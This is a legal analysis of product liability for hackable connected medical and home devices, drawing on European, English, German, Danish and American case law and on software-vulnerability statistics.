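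Burton went further and ruled that the service's ability to avoid the risk was irrelevant. He had heard about twenty days of evidence on what a blood service ought to have done, and it seemed to him very much like an argument about fault. He applied the same rule to claimants, who could not argue that a producer should have found a safer method unless they sued in negligence. Hickinbottom later disagreed in *Wilkes*, and the ruling on avoidability remains the most doubtful part of Burton's judgment. But the blood claimants would have had a good case without that ruling, because the danger was unknown to the public and absent from most of the bags.

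The Danish test should lead to the same result if "known" means known to the public. The fact that a danger is unavoidable helps a Danish producer only when people also know about it, and patients did not know that the blood they received might carry hepatitis.

American patients with the same complaint have mostly lost. The Supreme Court of Illinois once held a supplier strictly liable for infected blood, but the legislature then gave blood banks immunity, and most other states passed similar "blood-shield" statutes. Britain had no such statute. Lawmakers can exempt a product from strict liability if they consider it necessary enough.

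The blood service's last defence was that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Burton rejected it because, as CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains, the service knew that the defect might be present, and it did not matter that nobody could detect it in a particular bag. A producer may be excused if nobody could have known about a danger, and a danger that everybody knows and accepts may not be a defect. But the producer is exposed when specialists know about a danger and the public does not, as with a great many software vulnerabilities.

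### Can being hackable be an inherent danger?

A manufacturer could reasonably argue that the danger of hacking belongs to a connected insulin pump. Software errors are constant and largely unavoidable, as the European Law Institute concedes, and attackers will be able to exploit some of them. Most people have heard of hacking. A device with no connection is much harder to attack, but an automated system needs the glucose sensor to send its readings to the pump. On this view, a connected pump is like whiskey because its danger is commonly known and cannot be removed.

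Describing the danger as generally as this argument does would excuse almost any defect. Everyone knows that cars crash, but Buick was still held liable for a wheel made of bad wood. Injuries to a pump's wearer come from a particular weakness, such as the Medtronic pumps' failure to check properly who was sending a command, and never from hackability in general. Few patients knew about that weakness before the FDA's warning, and a pump can check its commands and still deliver insulin.

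Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja work through the problem for a Danish patient injured by an attack on a surgical robot. They consider three methods of attack. An attacker might covertly alter the robot's instructions, for instance by injecting commands to its motors, so that it jerks or stops. He might also take control of the robot over the network that carries the surgeon's commands, or falsify what the surgeon sees and feels at the console, which Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja call poisoning the feedback loop.

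They expect the manufacturer to claim that the danger is known because everybody has heard of cyberattacks, and they expect that claim to fail. They read the tobacco judgment as requiring knowledge about the product in question, and they think judges will not accept vague statements about attacks in general. The public does not know that cyberattacks can affect surgical robots, and the patient can challenge the manufacturer to produce documents that prove otherwise.

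Their reading may go slightly further than the tobacco judgment supports. According to the press reports, the court relied on what people knew about smoking, not on anything specific to Jensen's brand. A robot manufacturer could therefore argue that general knowledge about surgical robots is enough, without proof that patients knew about its own model. Even so, knowledge about surgical robots is much more specific than knowledge about computers, and patients do not seem to have it yet.

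On the second question, the manufacturer would argue that attackers constantly invent new techniques, so no defence can last. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja answer that some attacks are more preventable than others. They say manufacturers can build suitable defences against altered instructions and false feedback, although this is difficult in machines that combine software with moving parts. They make an exception for an attacker who takes control of the network. The hospital or its contractors run that network and the manufacturer cannot perfectly control it, so a court might accept that this danger is unavoidable. The manufacturer would still have to show that the danger was known. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja also warn that judges might decline to apply the test even if the answer to both questions were yes.

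The exception for network attacks seems too generous to manufacturers. A manufacturer cannot keep every intruder out of a hospital's network, but it can design a robot that accepts commands only from the surgeon's console and holds still when commands arrive late. An injury may therefore be preventable even if the intrusion was not. The manufacturer has a better case if the attacker cuts the connection halfway through an operation, since a robot controlled over a network cannot continue without it. Even then, a court could ask whether the robot stopped safely and whether the surgeon could take over by hand.

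One of Burton's two points does not help the victims of such attacks, because a vulnerability in the design is present in every unit of a model and there is no safe unit to compare with the one that caused the injury. But a danger does not become inherent merely because a whole series shares it. When the Court of Justice ruled on a group of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in 2015, it allowed national courts to treat every device in the group as defective because of the group's "abnormal potential for damage". Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) note in *Can a normally functioning medical device be a defective product?* that no one had to prove a fault in the individual patient's device. The word "abnormal" matters here because it excludes dangers that are normal for a product, such as a knife's potential to cut.

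A Danish hospital patient may not need to prove that a product was defective. Patients can apply free of charge to Patienterstatningen, the country's patient compensation scheme, which covers injuries from medical equipment that did not work properly during examination or treatment. Medicoindustrien (2026), the trade association for medical device companies, gives faulty prostheses and X-ray machines as examples. Someone who wears an insulin pump at home, or who is burgled because a smart lock failed, is more likely to have to prove a defect.

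### A working rule and its limits

These cases suggest that a danger belongs to the product when the public generally knows of that particular danger, nobody can remove it without defeating the product's purpose, and every properly made unit has it. If any of these conditions is not met, the danger may be a defect, and the court has to apply the ordinary standard to decide.

Suppose the smart lock's owner lets a lodger open the door by phone, and the lodger lets in a thief. This danger belongs to the product because anyone who shares access to a house knows that this can happen, no lock can share access and also prevent it, and all the locks are the same. If the thief forges a radio command instead, the lock fails two of the conditions, because buyers do not know about the weakness and a chip could largely fix it. That alone does not make the lock defective, because the chip might cost more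 than it saved.

Not all courts require every part of the rule. A court that applied comment i literally could excuse an obvious danger that a cheap guard would have removed. Burton would have compared the product with others on the market, but he would not have asked whether anyone could remove the danger.

How the rule applies also depends on how the parties describe the product's use. An older insulin pump can deliver insulin without a radio, so a patient may argue that the radio is a convenience and its dangers are avoidable. The manufacturer of an automated system will argue that communication is the product's purpose. Both descriptions are reasonable, and a manufacturer that defines the use broadly enough can make almost any danger look unavoidable.

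Public knowledge also changes. If attacks on pumps became as familiar as lung cancer, manufacturers could much more easily show that the danger was known. They would still have to show that nobody could remove it, which is why the second condition matters so much for software.

The hardest case is a careful manufacturer whose device checks every command and has passed thorough tests, but still contains an error that an attacker finds first. The public knows that complex software is never perfect, and nobody can make it so. In that respect, the general danger of software errors resembles the carcinogens in tobacco. But this error is a specific mistake in the code, which buyers knew nothing about and a programmer could have corrected on finding it. That makes it more like the hairline crack in the German bottle, which was defective despite the bottler's seven inspections.

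## Whether harm has to be frequent

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think rarity matters more when the standard is "unreasonably dangerous", so they advise injured patients to rely on the word "defect". Under the older Danish rules, they write, a danger is unreasonable only if the risk "occurs often or commonly", and attacks on surgical robots seem too rare to qualify. When they wrote in January 2022, nobody had publicly recorded such an attack in Denmark. German judges held that a mineral water bottle with a hairline crack was defective, even though mineral water bottles almost never explode.

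Under a rule like that, the first people hurt by a new kind of attack would lose their cases, and the manufacturer would become liable only after enough others had been hurt.

### A condition without a source

Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja cite a Danish textbook for the old term "danger", but no authority for the condition that the risk must be common. Their example of candy doesn't support that condition either. Candy harms many people without being unreasonably dangerous, but this leaves open whether a rare danger can be unreasonable. They also discuss the 1960 case about the oxygen machines, in which two patients won, and they mention no history of similar failures.

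Section 402A does not require harm to be frequent. Its comments compare a product's danger with what ordinary consumers know, and rarity tends to help the claimant because people learn about dangers that hurt many of them. Drinkers know that whiskey intoxicates, for example, but hardly any expect it to contain fusel oil. Requiring harm to be common would therefore exclude the dangers that consumers are least likely to expect.

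The condition also fits badly with the Danish rule on systemic damage, which excuses a producer when a danger is known and unavoidable. While attacks on robots were rare, the manufacturer could argue that the danger was not unreasonable. Once they were common, the danger would be known, and the manufacturer would only have to argue that it was also unavoidable. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja fear that Denmark's patient compensation scheme might similarly stop covering attacks if they became commonplace. A patient could then lose in court because attacks were too rare, or be refused compensation under the scheme because they were too frequent.

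The condition that harm be frequent perhaps comes from confusing three ways courts use frequency. A legal rule can make frequency an element of liability, so that a claim fails without it. Judges can also treat repeated similar accidents as evidence that something is wrong with a product. And when a court weighs risks against benefits, it multiplies the probability of harm by its severity. If a forged command has one chance in 100,000 of killing a pump's user, and the court values a death at €3 million, a precaution that removes the danger is worth up to €30 per pump. A manufacturer that saved €5 by leaving the danger in place would have acted unreasonably, even though such an attack is rare.

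### Eggs, strawberries and comment j

American law does have one rule that depends on how many people are at risk. Under comment j to section 402A, a seller may assume that people with common allergies, such as those to eggs or strawberries, know about them, and doesn't have to warn them. The seller must warn about an ingredient if a "substantial number of the population" is allergic to it and either the danger is not generally known or consumers would not expect to find the ingredient in that product. This duty applies only if the seller knew of the danger or could have discovered it with reasonable skill and foresight.

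A person with an extremely rare allergy will therefore usually lose. That result is easier to defend for warnings than for other defects, because nearly every substance causes a bad reaction in someone, and a label that listed every such reaction would be too long to read.

Comment j gives little support to a general requirement that harm be frequent. It applies to warnings about allergies, and the number that matters is how many people *could* be hurt, whether or not anyone has been. A forged radio command would harm any patient who depended on the pump for insulin, so even if a court applied the rule to a connected device, all of the device's users would count. Even for allergies, the later *Restatement (Third)* treats frequency as a factor to weigh against severity. According to one of its official comments, the more severe the reaction, the fewer people need to be at risk before the seller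 must warn them.

### The first recorded accident

The English case *Abouzaid v Mothercare* (2000) involved a product with no history of accidents. In 1990 a 12-year-old boy was helping to attach a sleeping bag to his little brother's pushchair. The bag fastened with elastic straps, one of which had a metal buckle. The strap slipped from his hand, and the buckle sprang back into his left eye and permanently damaged his sight.

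Mothercare pointed out that nobody had reported a similar accident, and the government's accident database contained nothing comparable. An expert thought no manufacturer could reasonably have been expected to recognise the danger in 1990. The Court of Appeal accepted that Mothercare had not been negligent. But the boy had also sued under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 Directive into British law, and he won that claim. The design let the buckle spring back at the user's face, and Mothercare had given no warning. Lord Justice Pill considered how vulnerable the eye is and how serious a blow to it can be, and he thought the public had been entitled to expect better.

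Mothercare also argued that nobody could have discovered the defect in 1990 because there had been no accident reports. The court was not persuaded that a lack of reports amounted to a lack of scientific or technical knowledge. Anyone could have found the danger by stretching the strap and letting go.

The absence of earlier accidents therefore defeated the negligence claim, because it suggests that a careful company would have noticed nothing. It hardly affected the claim under the European definition, where the court examines the product, since a strap that can put out an eye is just as dangerous before the first accident as after it. A security researcher who makes an insulin pump accept a stranger's command reveals a danger without anyone having to be hurt, much as stretching the strap does. The comparison slightly overstates the claimant's case, though, because finding a weakness in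 a radio protocol takes far more skill than letting go of a piece of elastic, and an accident can happen by chance, while an attack requires somebody to intend it.

### Pacemakers that might have failed

The boy in *Abouzaid* could show what had gone wrong with the product that hurt him. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH gegen AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015) instead concerned heart devices that may have been working perfectly when surgeons removed them. The judgment covered two German disputes, one about pacemakers and one about an implanted defibrillator, which gives the heart an electric shock when its rhythm becomes dangerous.

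In July 2005 the company that imported the pacemakers wrote to doctors that a component sealing the devices might gradually decay. The battery could then run out early, and the pacemaker could stop stimulating the heart without warning. Doctors could identify some devices that had already developed the fault, but no test could predict which others would. The final German judgment on the pacemakers, *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015) by the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), gives the figures. Of 78,000 pacemakers sold, about 28,000 were still in patients' bodies worldwide. The company predicted that between 0.17 and 0.51 per cent of these would fail during their remaining life, which comes to roughly 50 to 140 devices. Six months later it raised the estimate to between 0.31 and 0.88 per cent.

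By the company's own figures, more than 99 in 100 of the pacemakers would never develop the fault. But an expert estimated that they were 17 to 20 times as likely to fail as pacemakers usually are.

Two patients had their pacemakers replaced in the autumn of 2005. The company supplied the new devices free, and the patients' health insurer sued for €2,655.38 in one case and €5,914.07 in the other, based on the cost of the original implantations. Nobody had examined the old pacemakers before they were destroyed, so nobody could say whether either had been faulty.

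The defibrillator's magnetic switch could stick in the closed position. If it stuck while a particular setting was on, the device would no longer recognise a life-threatening heart rhythm or give the shock that might save the patient. According to the companion judgment of the same date and title, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015), the manufacturer had confirmed four such malfunctions among 46,000 devices, about one in 11,500, and suspected a fifth. The devices beeped when the switch closed, which had alerted patients or their doctors. No patient had suffered any harm apart from having a device replaced.

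EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* reports that the importer argued that the expectations of medical specialists should decide the matter, and that no implant is ever completely safe. The German judges were inclined to consider the patient's expectations instead. Because a faulty device could kill, they thought a patient was entitled to expect a failure rate close to zero. They asked the Court of Justice whether an implant is defective merely because similar devices have a significantly higher risk of failure, or because a significant number of devices in the same series have malfunctioned.

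The Court of Justice answered that when a potential defect has come to light in a group or series of such devices, a court may classify every device in it as defective without proof that the particular device has a fault. Lawyers can call this a production-series defect. The Court reasoned that patients who depend on these devices are especially vulnerable and so are entitled to particularly high safety. It also reasoned that the lack of safety in such products lies in their "abnormal potential for damage", as *Don't skip a beat*, a legal commentary on the case, gives the English wording.

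The Court also held that the cost of an operation to replace a defective implant counts as damage from personal injury if the operation is necessary to overcome the defect. The pacemakers met this condition because the importer had advised doctors to consider replacing them. For the defibrillators, the importer had advised doctors only to switch off the magnet function, and the Court left the German judges to decide whether that was enough to overcome the defect.

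In June 2015 the Bundesgerichtshof held both kinds of device defective. The pacemaker insurer won its case. The court sent the defibrillator case back to a lower court, which had not established whether the patient needed a new device. The finding of a defect did not depend on the faulty switch that the hospital had reported in his defibrillator.

### "Potential" or "probability"

The defibrillator ruling is very hard to reconcile with a requirement that harm be frequent. The malfunction affected about 0.009 per cent of the devices, and the only injuries it had caused came from replacing them. If harm had to be common before a product could be defective under the 1985 Directive, the insurer could not have shown a defect.

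The two German judgments treat frequency somewhat differently. The Bundesgerichtshof called the pacemakers defective because their groups had a noticeably higher risk of failure, relying on the expert's comparison with ordinary pacemakers. In the defibrillator judgment, it made no such comparison for the four malfunctions. A potentially fatal fault in the series was enough. The law firm Noerr concludes that the Court of Justice regarded both figures as sufficient. This slightly overstates the ruling, because the Court of Justice stated only the principle and mentioned neither figure in its reasoning. The German judges then applied that principle.

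The German questions referred to a "significantly" higher risk and a "significant" number of malfunctions, but the Court's answer referred only to a potential defect, which left out the words that would have required a court to count malfunctions. Bergkamp (2015), in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?*, complained that the Court had not answered the questions and had painted "with a broad brush". The criticism is fair on this point. Under the Court's wording, a single malfunction in a million implants could be a potential defect, and it is hard to believe that the Court would want surgeons to replace all the others at the manufacturer's expense.

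Much depends on whether "abnormal potential for damage" refers to how likely the damage is or to how bad it would be. The Court's press office seems to have leaned towards likelihood in at least one language. The Portuguese press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Quando um dispositivo médico apresenta um defeito potencial* (2015), refers to an abnormal *probability* of damage. But the release is not an official document, and the German judgment uses a word that means potential. The Bundesgerichtshof likewise wrote of an exceptional potential for damage. Reading the phrase as severity fits its defibrillator ruling much better, since four malfunctions in 46,000 is hardly an abnormal probability on its own.

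The commentary *Don't skip a beat* reads the judgment as a sliding scale, on which the threshold for liability falls as the potential damage rises. It also raises the worry that manufacturers would pass the cost on and price poorer patients out of these devices. That is an objection to the wisdom of the rule, and the sliding scale still seems to describe the rule correctly. On this reading, frequency still matters somewhat when the possible harm is modest.

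To apply the ruling to connected devices, a court would first have to decide which products it covers. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, predicted that claimants would try to extend it to everything, but argued that it covers only products with vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. The law firm Michelmores also doubts that it applies outside healthcare, partly because the only remedy for a suspect implant is an operation, but reports that some commentators disagree. The ruling almost certainly doesn't cover the smart lock, but it probably covers an insulin pump, because users depend on the pump and a wrong dose can kill, although replacing it requires no surgery.

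The rule helps most when a fault affects some units and nobody can tell which, as with the decaying seals. A patient whose pump has a design vulnerability doesn't need the rule, because anyone can find the same weakness in another pump of that model. For that patient, the useful part of *Boston Scientific* is its reasoning about severity, under which a court need not wait for injuries.

### A narrower wording in 2024

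Recital 30 of the 2024 Directive adopts a stricter version of the production-series rule. Under the recital, a court should be able to find a product defective without establishing that it actually has a defect, if it belongs to the same series as a product "already proven to be defective". The Court of Justice had required only a potential defect in the series.

The recital is stricter if read literally. A manufacturer's letter predicting that some seals would decay might show a potential defect, but it would not prove that any particular pacemaker was defective. The claimant would first have to find a pacemaker that had failed and prove why. The recital doesn't specify whether a court must make that finding or a laboratory could. If only a court's finding counted, the rule would not help the first claimant in any series.

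The difference may be small. Recitals do not bind judges as articles do, and Article 7 contains no such limit. The legislators apparently meant to preserve the case law for high-risk products, and they mention life-sustaining medical devices only as an example. The four confirmed switches would probably meet even the stricter wording. Neither version requires a minimum number of failures, since one product "already proven to be defective" is enough.

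### Seven hundred burns

A court's view of an injury rate can depend on what the number of injuries is divided by. In February 1992, Stella Liebeck, who was 79, bought a cup of coffee at a McDonald's drive-through in Albuquerque, New Mexico. She was sitting in the passenger seat of a parked car with the cup between her knees when she pulled off the lid and spilled the coffee into her lap. She suffered third-degree burns and needed skin grafts. McDonald's required its restaurants to keep coffee at 180 to 190 degrees Fahrenheit (82 to 88 degrees Celsius).

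In *Liebeck v McDonald's Restaurants* (1994), Liebeck's lawyer argued that the company's coffee was hot enough to be unreasonably dangerous. McDonald's had received about 700 complaints of burns in ten years. A consultant testifying for the company calculated this as one complaint for every 24 million cups, which he considered practically zero. The jury still found McDonald's liable. It awarded $200,000 in compensation, less 20 per cent for Liebeck's own carelessness, and $2.7 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $480,000. The two sides then settled.

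The rate of one in 24 million is low mostly because people seldom spill coffee and then complain to the company. Liebeck criticized the temperature, which has little effect on how often people spill coffee but a great effect on how badly they are burned. To assess her criticism, one would want to know what share of spills cause deep burns at 85 degrees and what share do at 65. The 700 complaints were more useful for showing that McDonald's knew about the burns. Strict liability does not require that knowledge, but it matters a good deal to a jury considering punitive damages.

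In *Bogle v McDonald's Restaurants* (2002), the English judge Mr Justice Field decided against 36 people, most of them scalded as children. He found that McDonald's would have had to serve its drinks at 55 to 60°C to avoid the risk of deep burns. He reasoned that people want their tea and coffee hotter than that and know that a spilled hot drink can scald somebody badly. They expect the restaurant to take precautions, such as secure lids and trained staff, but not to stop selling hot drinks. The drinks were therefore as safe as people were entitled to expect.

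The two outcomes don't show that American law requires fewer injuries than English law, because one was a jury's verdict on the evidence it heard and the other was a judge's reasoned decision. Field's reasoning would have applied almost equally well to twice as many complaints, since he treated the heat as a known and inherent danger of hot drinks. In his view, no number of burns would make that danger a defect unless they revealed something unusual about McDonald's drinks.

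Manufacturers of connected devices can make a calculation similar to the company's. A manufacturer whose pumps have delivered a hundred million doses can truthfully report no attacks. That record is some evidence of how often people try to attack pumps, but it is hardly any evidence of what happens to a patient when someone does.

### When the statistics are the whole case

Sometimes a claimant's only evidence is statistical. In *Gee v DePuy International* (2018), 312 people sued over an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. Friction between the two released tiny metal particles, which in some patients damaged the surrounding tissue, so the hip had to be replaced.

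The claimants first argued that the tendency to cause such reactions was itself the defect. Mrs Justice Andrews rejected this because every artificial hip wears and sheds debris, and any of them may need to be replaced. The claimants therefore had to prove that this model carried an abnormal risk compared with the alternatives available when it reached the market in 2002. She was willing to consider later evidence, including records of how many patients had needed a second operation.

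Those records turned out to be unreliable for this purpose. After regulators and newspapers warned about metal hips, doctors examined patients more closely and operated sooner, so some of the additional operations were due more to the warnings than to the hip itself. Patients with different types of hip also differed in age and activity. After the experts tried to adjust for these factors, the claimants could not show that the risk was materially higher, and they lost.

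The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), an appeal from Scotland. John Hastings had received a different metal hip in 2009. He pointed to widespread concern among surgeons, safety notices reporting a high rate of repeat operations, and the product's withdrawal from the market. But later, more careful analysis found no reliable evidence that the hip had performed worse than those it was meant to replace. The court held that this analysis removed whatever support the notices had given his case.

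Hastings and the claimants in *Gee* had to prove that harm was more common than with other artificial hips, not that it was common in absolute terms. They needed the comparison because the harm they had suffered also happens to people with good hips. Liability for the German pacemakers rested on the same kind of comparison. Their failure rate was 17 to 20 times the normal rate, a difference so large that no dispute about methods would have changed the result.

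Very rare harms are hard to detect statistically. If a fault in a pump doubled a patient's risk of a dangerous overdose from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the expected number of overdoses among 5,000 patients would rise from 0.5 to 1. Even with the fault, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that none of them had an overdose. A court that required a statistical difference would almost never find such a pump defective.

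Claimants don't need statistics to prove most security failures, because accepting a stranger's command is not an occasional failure common to all pumps. An expert can show how the command gets through, as the expert in *Cronin* could show the holes in the metal, without knowing how many other pumps have accepted such commands. Statistics become important again if the expert cannot identify the fault, for example when patients with one model seem to suffer more unexplained overdoses than patients with another.

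### What the frequency of attacks can change

If the first patient injured by an attack on a surgical robot had sued in an American state that follows section 402A, the absence of earlier attacks would have helped the patient show that ordinary people did not contemplate the danger. The manufacturer could still have argued that, without earlier attacks, it had no reason to take precautions, but that is a negligence argument.

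In a state that weighs a product's risks against its benefits, the rarity of a harm would help the manufacturer, but only up to a point. Because a surgical robot can tear a blood vessel, an inexpensive safeguard would be worth having even against an unlikely threat. An attack can also be rare and still foreseeable. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja themselves argue that a manufacturer must account for attacks through vulnerabilities it has not yet discovered, and that only extraordinary attacks should excuse it.

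A European court would probably give rarity the least weight when a machine can kill. Courts found a defect in both *Abouzaid* and *Boston Scientific*, the defibrillator case, despite almost no recorded harm, and recital 30 preserves the high safety expectations on which *Boston Scientific* relied. Less is at stake with a smart lock or a fitness tracker, so the manufacturer has more room to argue that nobody is entitled to protection from a very rare attack.

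There is too little authority to be sure whether the older Danish rules require harm to be frequent. If a Danish court still had to decide whether a hospital's wrecked infusion pump had been "unreasonably dangerous", it could treat frequency as one consideration among several, and nothing Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja cite would require it to give frequency more weight. Their advice to rely on the word "defect" is sound for patients, but mainly because the Directive governs nearly all patients' claims.

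## Whether recurring vulnerabilities make a connected device defective

Surgical robots have almost no history of attacks, but home cameras and routers have a long one. In July 2026 SANS (2026), a security training organisation, reported a new type of internet-wide scan for Hikvision cameras. It has followed Hikvision's products for years because they have had many vulnerabilities. Someone harmed through such a device will want to use its history against the manufacturer. How much the history helps depends on whether it shows a class of mistake that many manufacturers make, a string of mistakes by one manufacturer, or repeated attacks through the same vulnerability.

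### Classes, manufacturers and attacks

Security specialists give each publicly reported vulnerability a number and sort vulnerabilities into classes by cause. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the classification, ranks the classes every year by how often they occur and how severe they are on average. According to the *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025), the 2025 ranking drew on 39,080 reports published between June 2024 and June 2025. In the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page, came first for the second year running. Missing authorisation, a failure to check whether a user is allowed to do something, rose from ninth to fourth.

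*Beyond Smart Homes* (Rezaei, Bayhan and colleagues, 2026) classified 14,696 connected-device vulnerabilities reported between 2013 and 2024. In healthcare devices, such as infusion pumps and patient monitors, most of the common mistakes concerned passwords and access, including passwords built permanently into the product. In consumer devices, memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place, and failures to check incoming data were more common. In 2024, researchers and manufacturers reported 527 vulnerabilities in consumer products and 1,085 in industrial ones.

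Manufacturers also repeat their own mistakes. Rezaei and colleagues calculated the share of each manufacturer's vulnerabilities in each class, separately for each type of product, such as routers or cameras. They compared these profiles on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The median similarity was 0.17 between different types of product from the same manufacturer, 0.10 between the same type of product from different manufacturers, and close to zero between unrelated products. A manufacturer's routers therefore tend to have vulnerabilities slightly more like those of its own cameras than those of a competitor's routers.

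The researchers attribute this to shared code and working habits. *Detecting Logic Vulnerabilities Across the Contract and Device Layers of Blockchain-Enabled IoT* (2026) likewise reports that manufacturers reuse code across product families, so a vulnerability in one product usually affects many others. But 0.17 is low, and a manufacturer's record is weak evidence of what is wrong with any particular device.

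Security companies publish the fullest counts of vulnerabilities used in attacks. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counted 884 vulnerabilities, in products of all kinds, for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Of these, 181 were in routers, firewalls and other equipment that connects a network to the internet, according to VulnCheck's *Exploring the Network Edge* (2026). Totolink's wireless routers accounted for 21 of the 181, and D-Link's for nine. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted another 495 for the first half of 2026.

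### What the counts leave out

None of these figures measures how many people a product has harmed or how likely a particular device is to harm anyone. A vulnerability counts once whether it affects a hundred locks or a million.

The totals also vary by source. VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities, while Recorded Future (2026), another security company, identified 215 actively exploited vulnerabilities over the same six months. CISA's official American catalogue contained only 43 of the 181 vulnerabilities in network equipment. VulnCheck suggests that CISA concentrates on products found on federal networks, and that it normally lists a vulnerability only if a fix exists.

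A manufacturer that invites researchers to report problems and publishes every fix will look worse than a secretive competitor because more of its vulnerabilities are counted. VulnCheck found that many Chinese companies do not publish their vulnerabilities, and that some manufacturers did not reply even when it told them about ongoing attacks. Labelling also affects the counts. MITRE found that one large contributor often filed a vulnerability under both a specific class and a general one. MITRE deleted the duplicates because they distorted the ranking.

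The order of the classes is different among vulnerabilities that attackers have used. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, which covers 182 exploited vulnerabilities, cross-site scripting falls from first place to tenth. Missing authentication for a critical function, which lets anyone give an important command, rises from twenty-first to fourth. It may belong even higher, since attacks involving authentication can be difficult to detect, according to MITRE.

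A court should therefore not conclude that a lock with forty reported vulnerabilities is less safe than a lock with two. It would learn more from evidence that the manufacturer had corrected a mistake in one lock and then sold another model with the same mistake. That evidence would strongly support a finding of negligence and show that a safer design was available.

### "Unforgivable" vulnerabilities

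In *Unforgivable Vulnerabilities*, Christey (2007) proposed a crude way to find the least excusable recurring mistakes by trying the most obvious attacks on the most heavily used part of a product. He argued that if an unskilled attacker can break in within minutes, the developer has systematically disregarded secure practice.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) turned this idea into a scoring method in January 2025. The NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* reports that most of Christey's 13 examples still exist in some form. The agency wanted to pressure the market, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Eradicate “Unforgivable” Vulnerabilities*, and the British government was also preparing a voluntary code of practice for software vendors.

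The NCSC started from MITRE's 25 most dangerous classes of vulnerability for 2023 and identified 11 general remedies for them. It gives each remedy one to three points each for cost, how poorly developers understand it, and technical difficulty. A total of three or four is easy, five or six is medium, and seven to nine is hard. The agency calls a vulnerability unforgivable if at least one of its remedies is easy. In its worked example, a vulnerability with one easy remedy and two medium ones was unforgivable. The agency scores remedies as if developers applied them from the start, since adding them later costs far more.

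| Class of vulnerability | Remedies and their scores | Is there an easy remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| Commands slipped into a database query | Checking input (3), encoding output (3), using vetted libraries (6) | Yes |
| Writing outside the allotted memory | Checking input (3), using vetted libraries (6), choosing a safer language (8) | Yes |
| Improper authentication | Using vetted libraries (6) | No |
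| Missing authentication for a critical function | Using vetted libraries (6), secure architecture and design (7) | No |
| Passwords built into the product | Secure architecture and design (7) | No |

The last three rows are surprising. Putting the same permanent password into every unit seems to be one of the least excusable security mistakes, yet the method rates it as hard to avoid because the only remedy listed is the very broad "secure architecture and design". A lock that accepts commands from anyone would also escape the label. A court that applied the scores mechanically would forgive some of the mistakes that most endanger users of connected devices.

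The scores still help to estimate *C*, the cost of the precaution in the formula for weighing risks against benefits, but they do not measure the probability or size of the harm. Calling a vulnerability "unforgivable" also judges the developer, and strict liability does not require that judgment. A forgivable vulnerability can still make a lock defective, just as a hairline crack made the German water bottle defective.

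### Why past attacks are a poor guide

Unlike wear, which causes scattered failures at a rate engineers can measure, a vulnerability in a lock's design exists in every copy, and attackers choose when and where to exploit it.

Suppose a company has sold 10,000 locks, and each has a spring with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in a given year. The company should expect about ten failures a year, and the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000. Now suppose the springs are sound but all the locks accept forged commands, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody writes a program to exploit this and opens all 10,000. The long-run average is still ten failures a year, but in 999 years out of 1,000 there are none.

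Five years without a broken spring would therefore be excellent evidence that the springs are better than the engineers feared, but we would learn very little from five years without an attack, since they would be almost certain on these figures. Even if the yearly chance of a mass attack were one in five, the chance of going five years without one would still be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

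Attacks on connected devices can come suddenly, even years after a vulnerability becomes public. Trinity Cyber's *Key Vulnerability Trends in 2026* (2026) reports that the company blocked about 62,000 attacks in February and 1.25 million in March. The vulnerability it highlights for March was in D-Link cameras and had been in the public catalogue since 2020, although the March total includes attacks on other products. According to VulnCheck, someone published a working attack on a D-Link home router in July 2015, but the first recorded exploitation came in February 2025. For almost ten years, D-Link could have truthfully said that nobody had recorded an attack.

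As with the insulin pump, a claimant hardly needs the production-series rule from *Boston Scientific*, since every copy has the same vulnerability. The dispute will be about whether the vulnerability makes the product unsafe, which depends on what the product does. A mistake that lets a stranger change the colour of a lamp annoys its owner, while the same mistake in a lock lets the stranger into the house. The lamp's vulnerability may also matter if the lamp shares a network with the lock. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) warns that attackers can use a less critical device to get into a network and then move on to other devices.

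### When a vulnerability is a defect in Europe

Under recital 32 of the European Union's 2024 Directive, a court can find a product defective "on account of its cybersecurity vulnerability", for example where the product fails to meet cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. Courts must consider those requirements under Article 7(2)(f). Because failing to meet them is only an example, a vulnerability can also be a defect where no specific rule forbids it. The general definition of a defect still applies, so not every vulnerability is a defect.

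The words "relevant to safety" exclude some security rules. *Position* (2024), an article on how regulation will affect security research, explains that the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, forbids products to use more data than their purpose needs. A lock that broke this rule by recording its owner's music preferences would be no easier to break into. The presumption of a defect in Article 10 has a similar limit, because the rule the manufacturer broke must be intended to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. A rule requiring locks to keep out unauthorised users would qualify if an intruder got in and injured the owner.

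Vulnerabilities often come to light, or become dangerous, years after a product is sold. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety" and supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. Suppose a lock resists every known attack when it is sold in 2027, researchers publish a new attack in 2029, and an intruder uses it in 2030. If the manufacturer could have supplied an update but never did, it cannot rely on the lock having been secure in 2027. It would have a stronger defence if it had supplied the update and the owner had not installed it.

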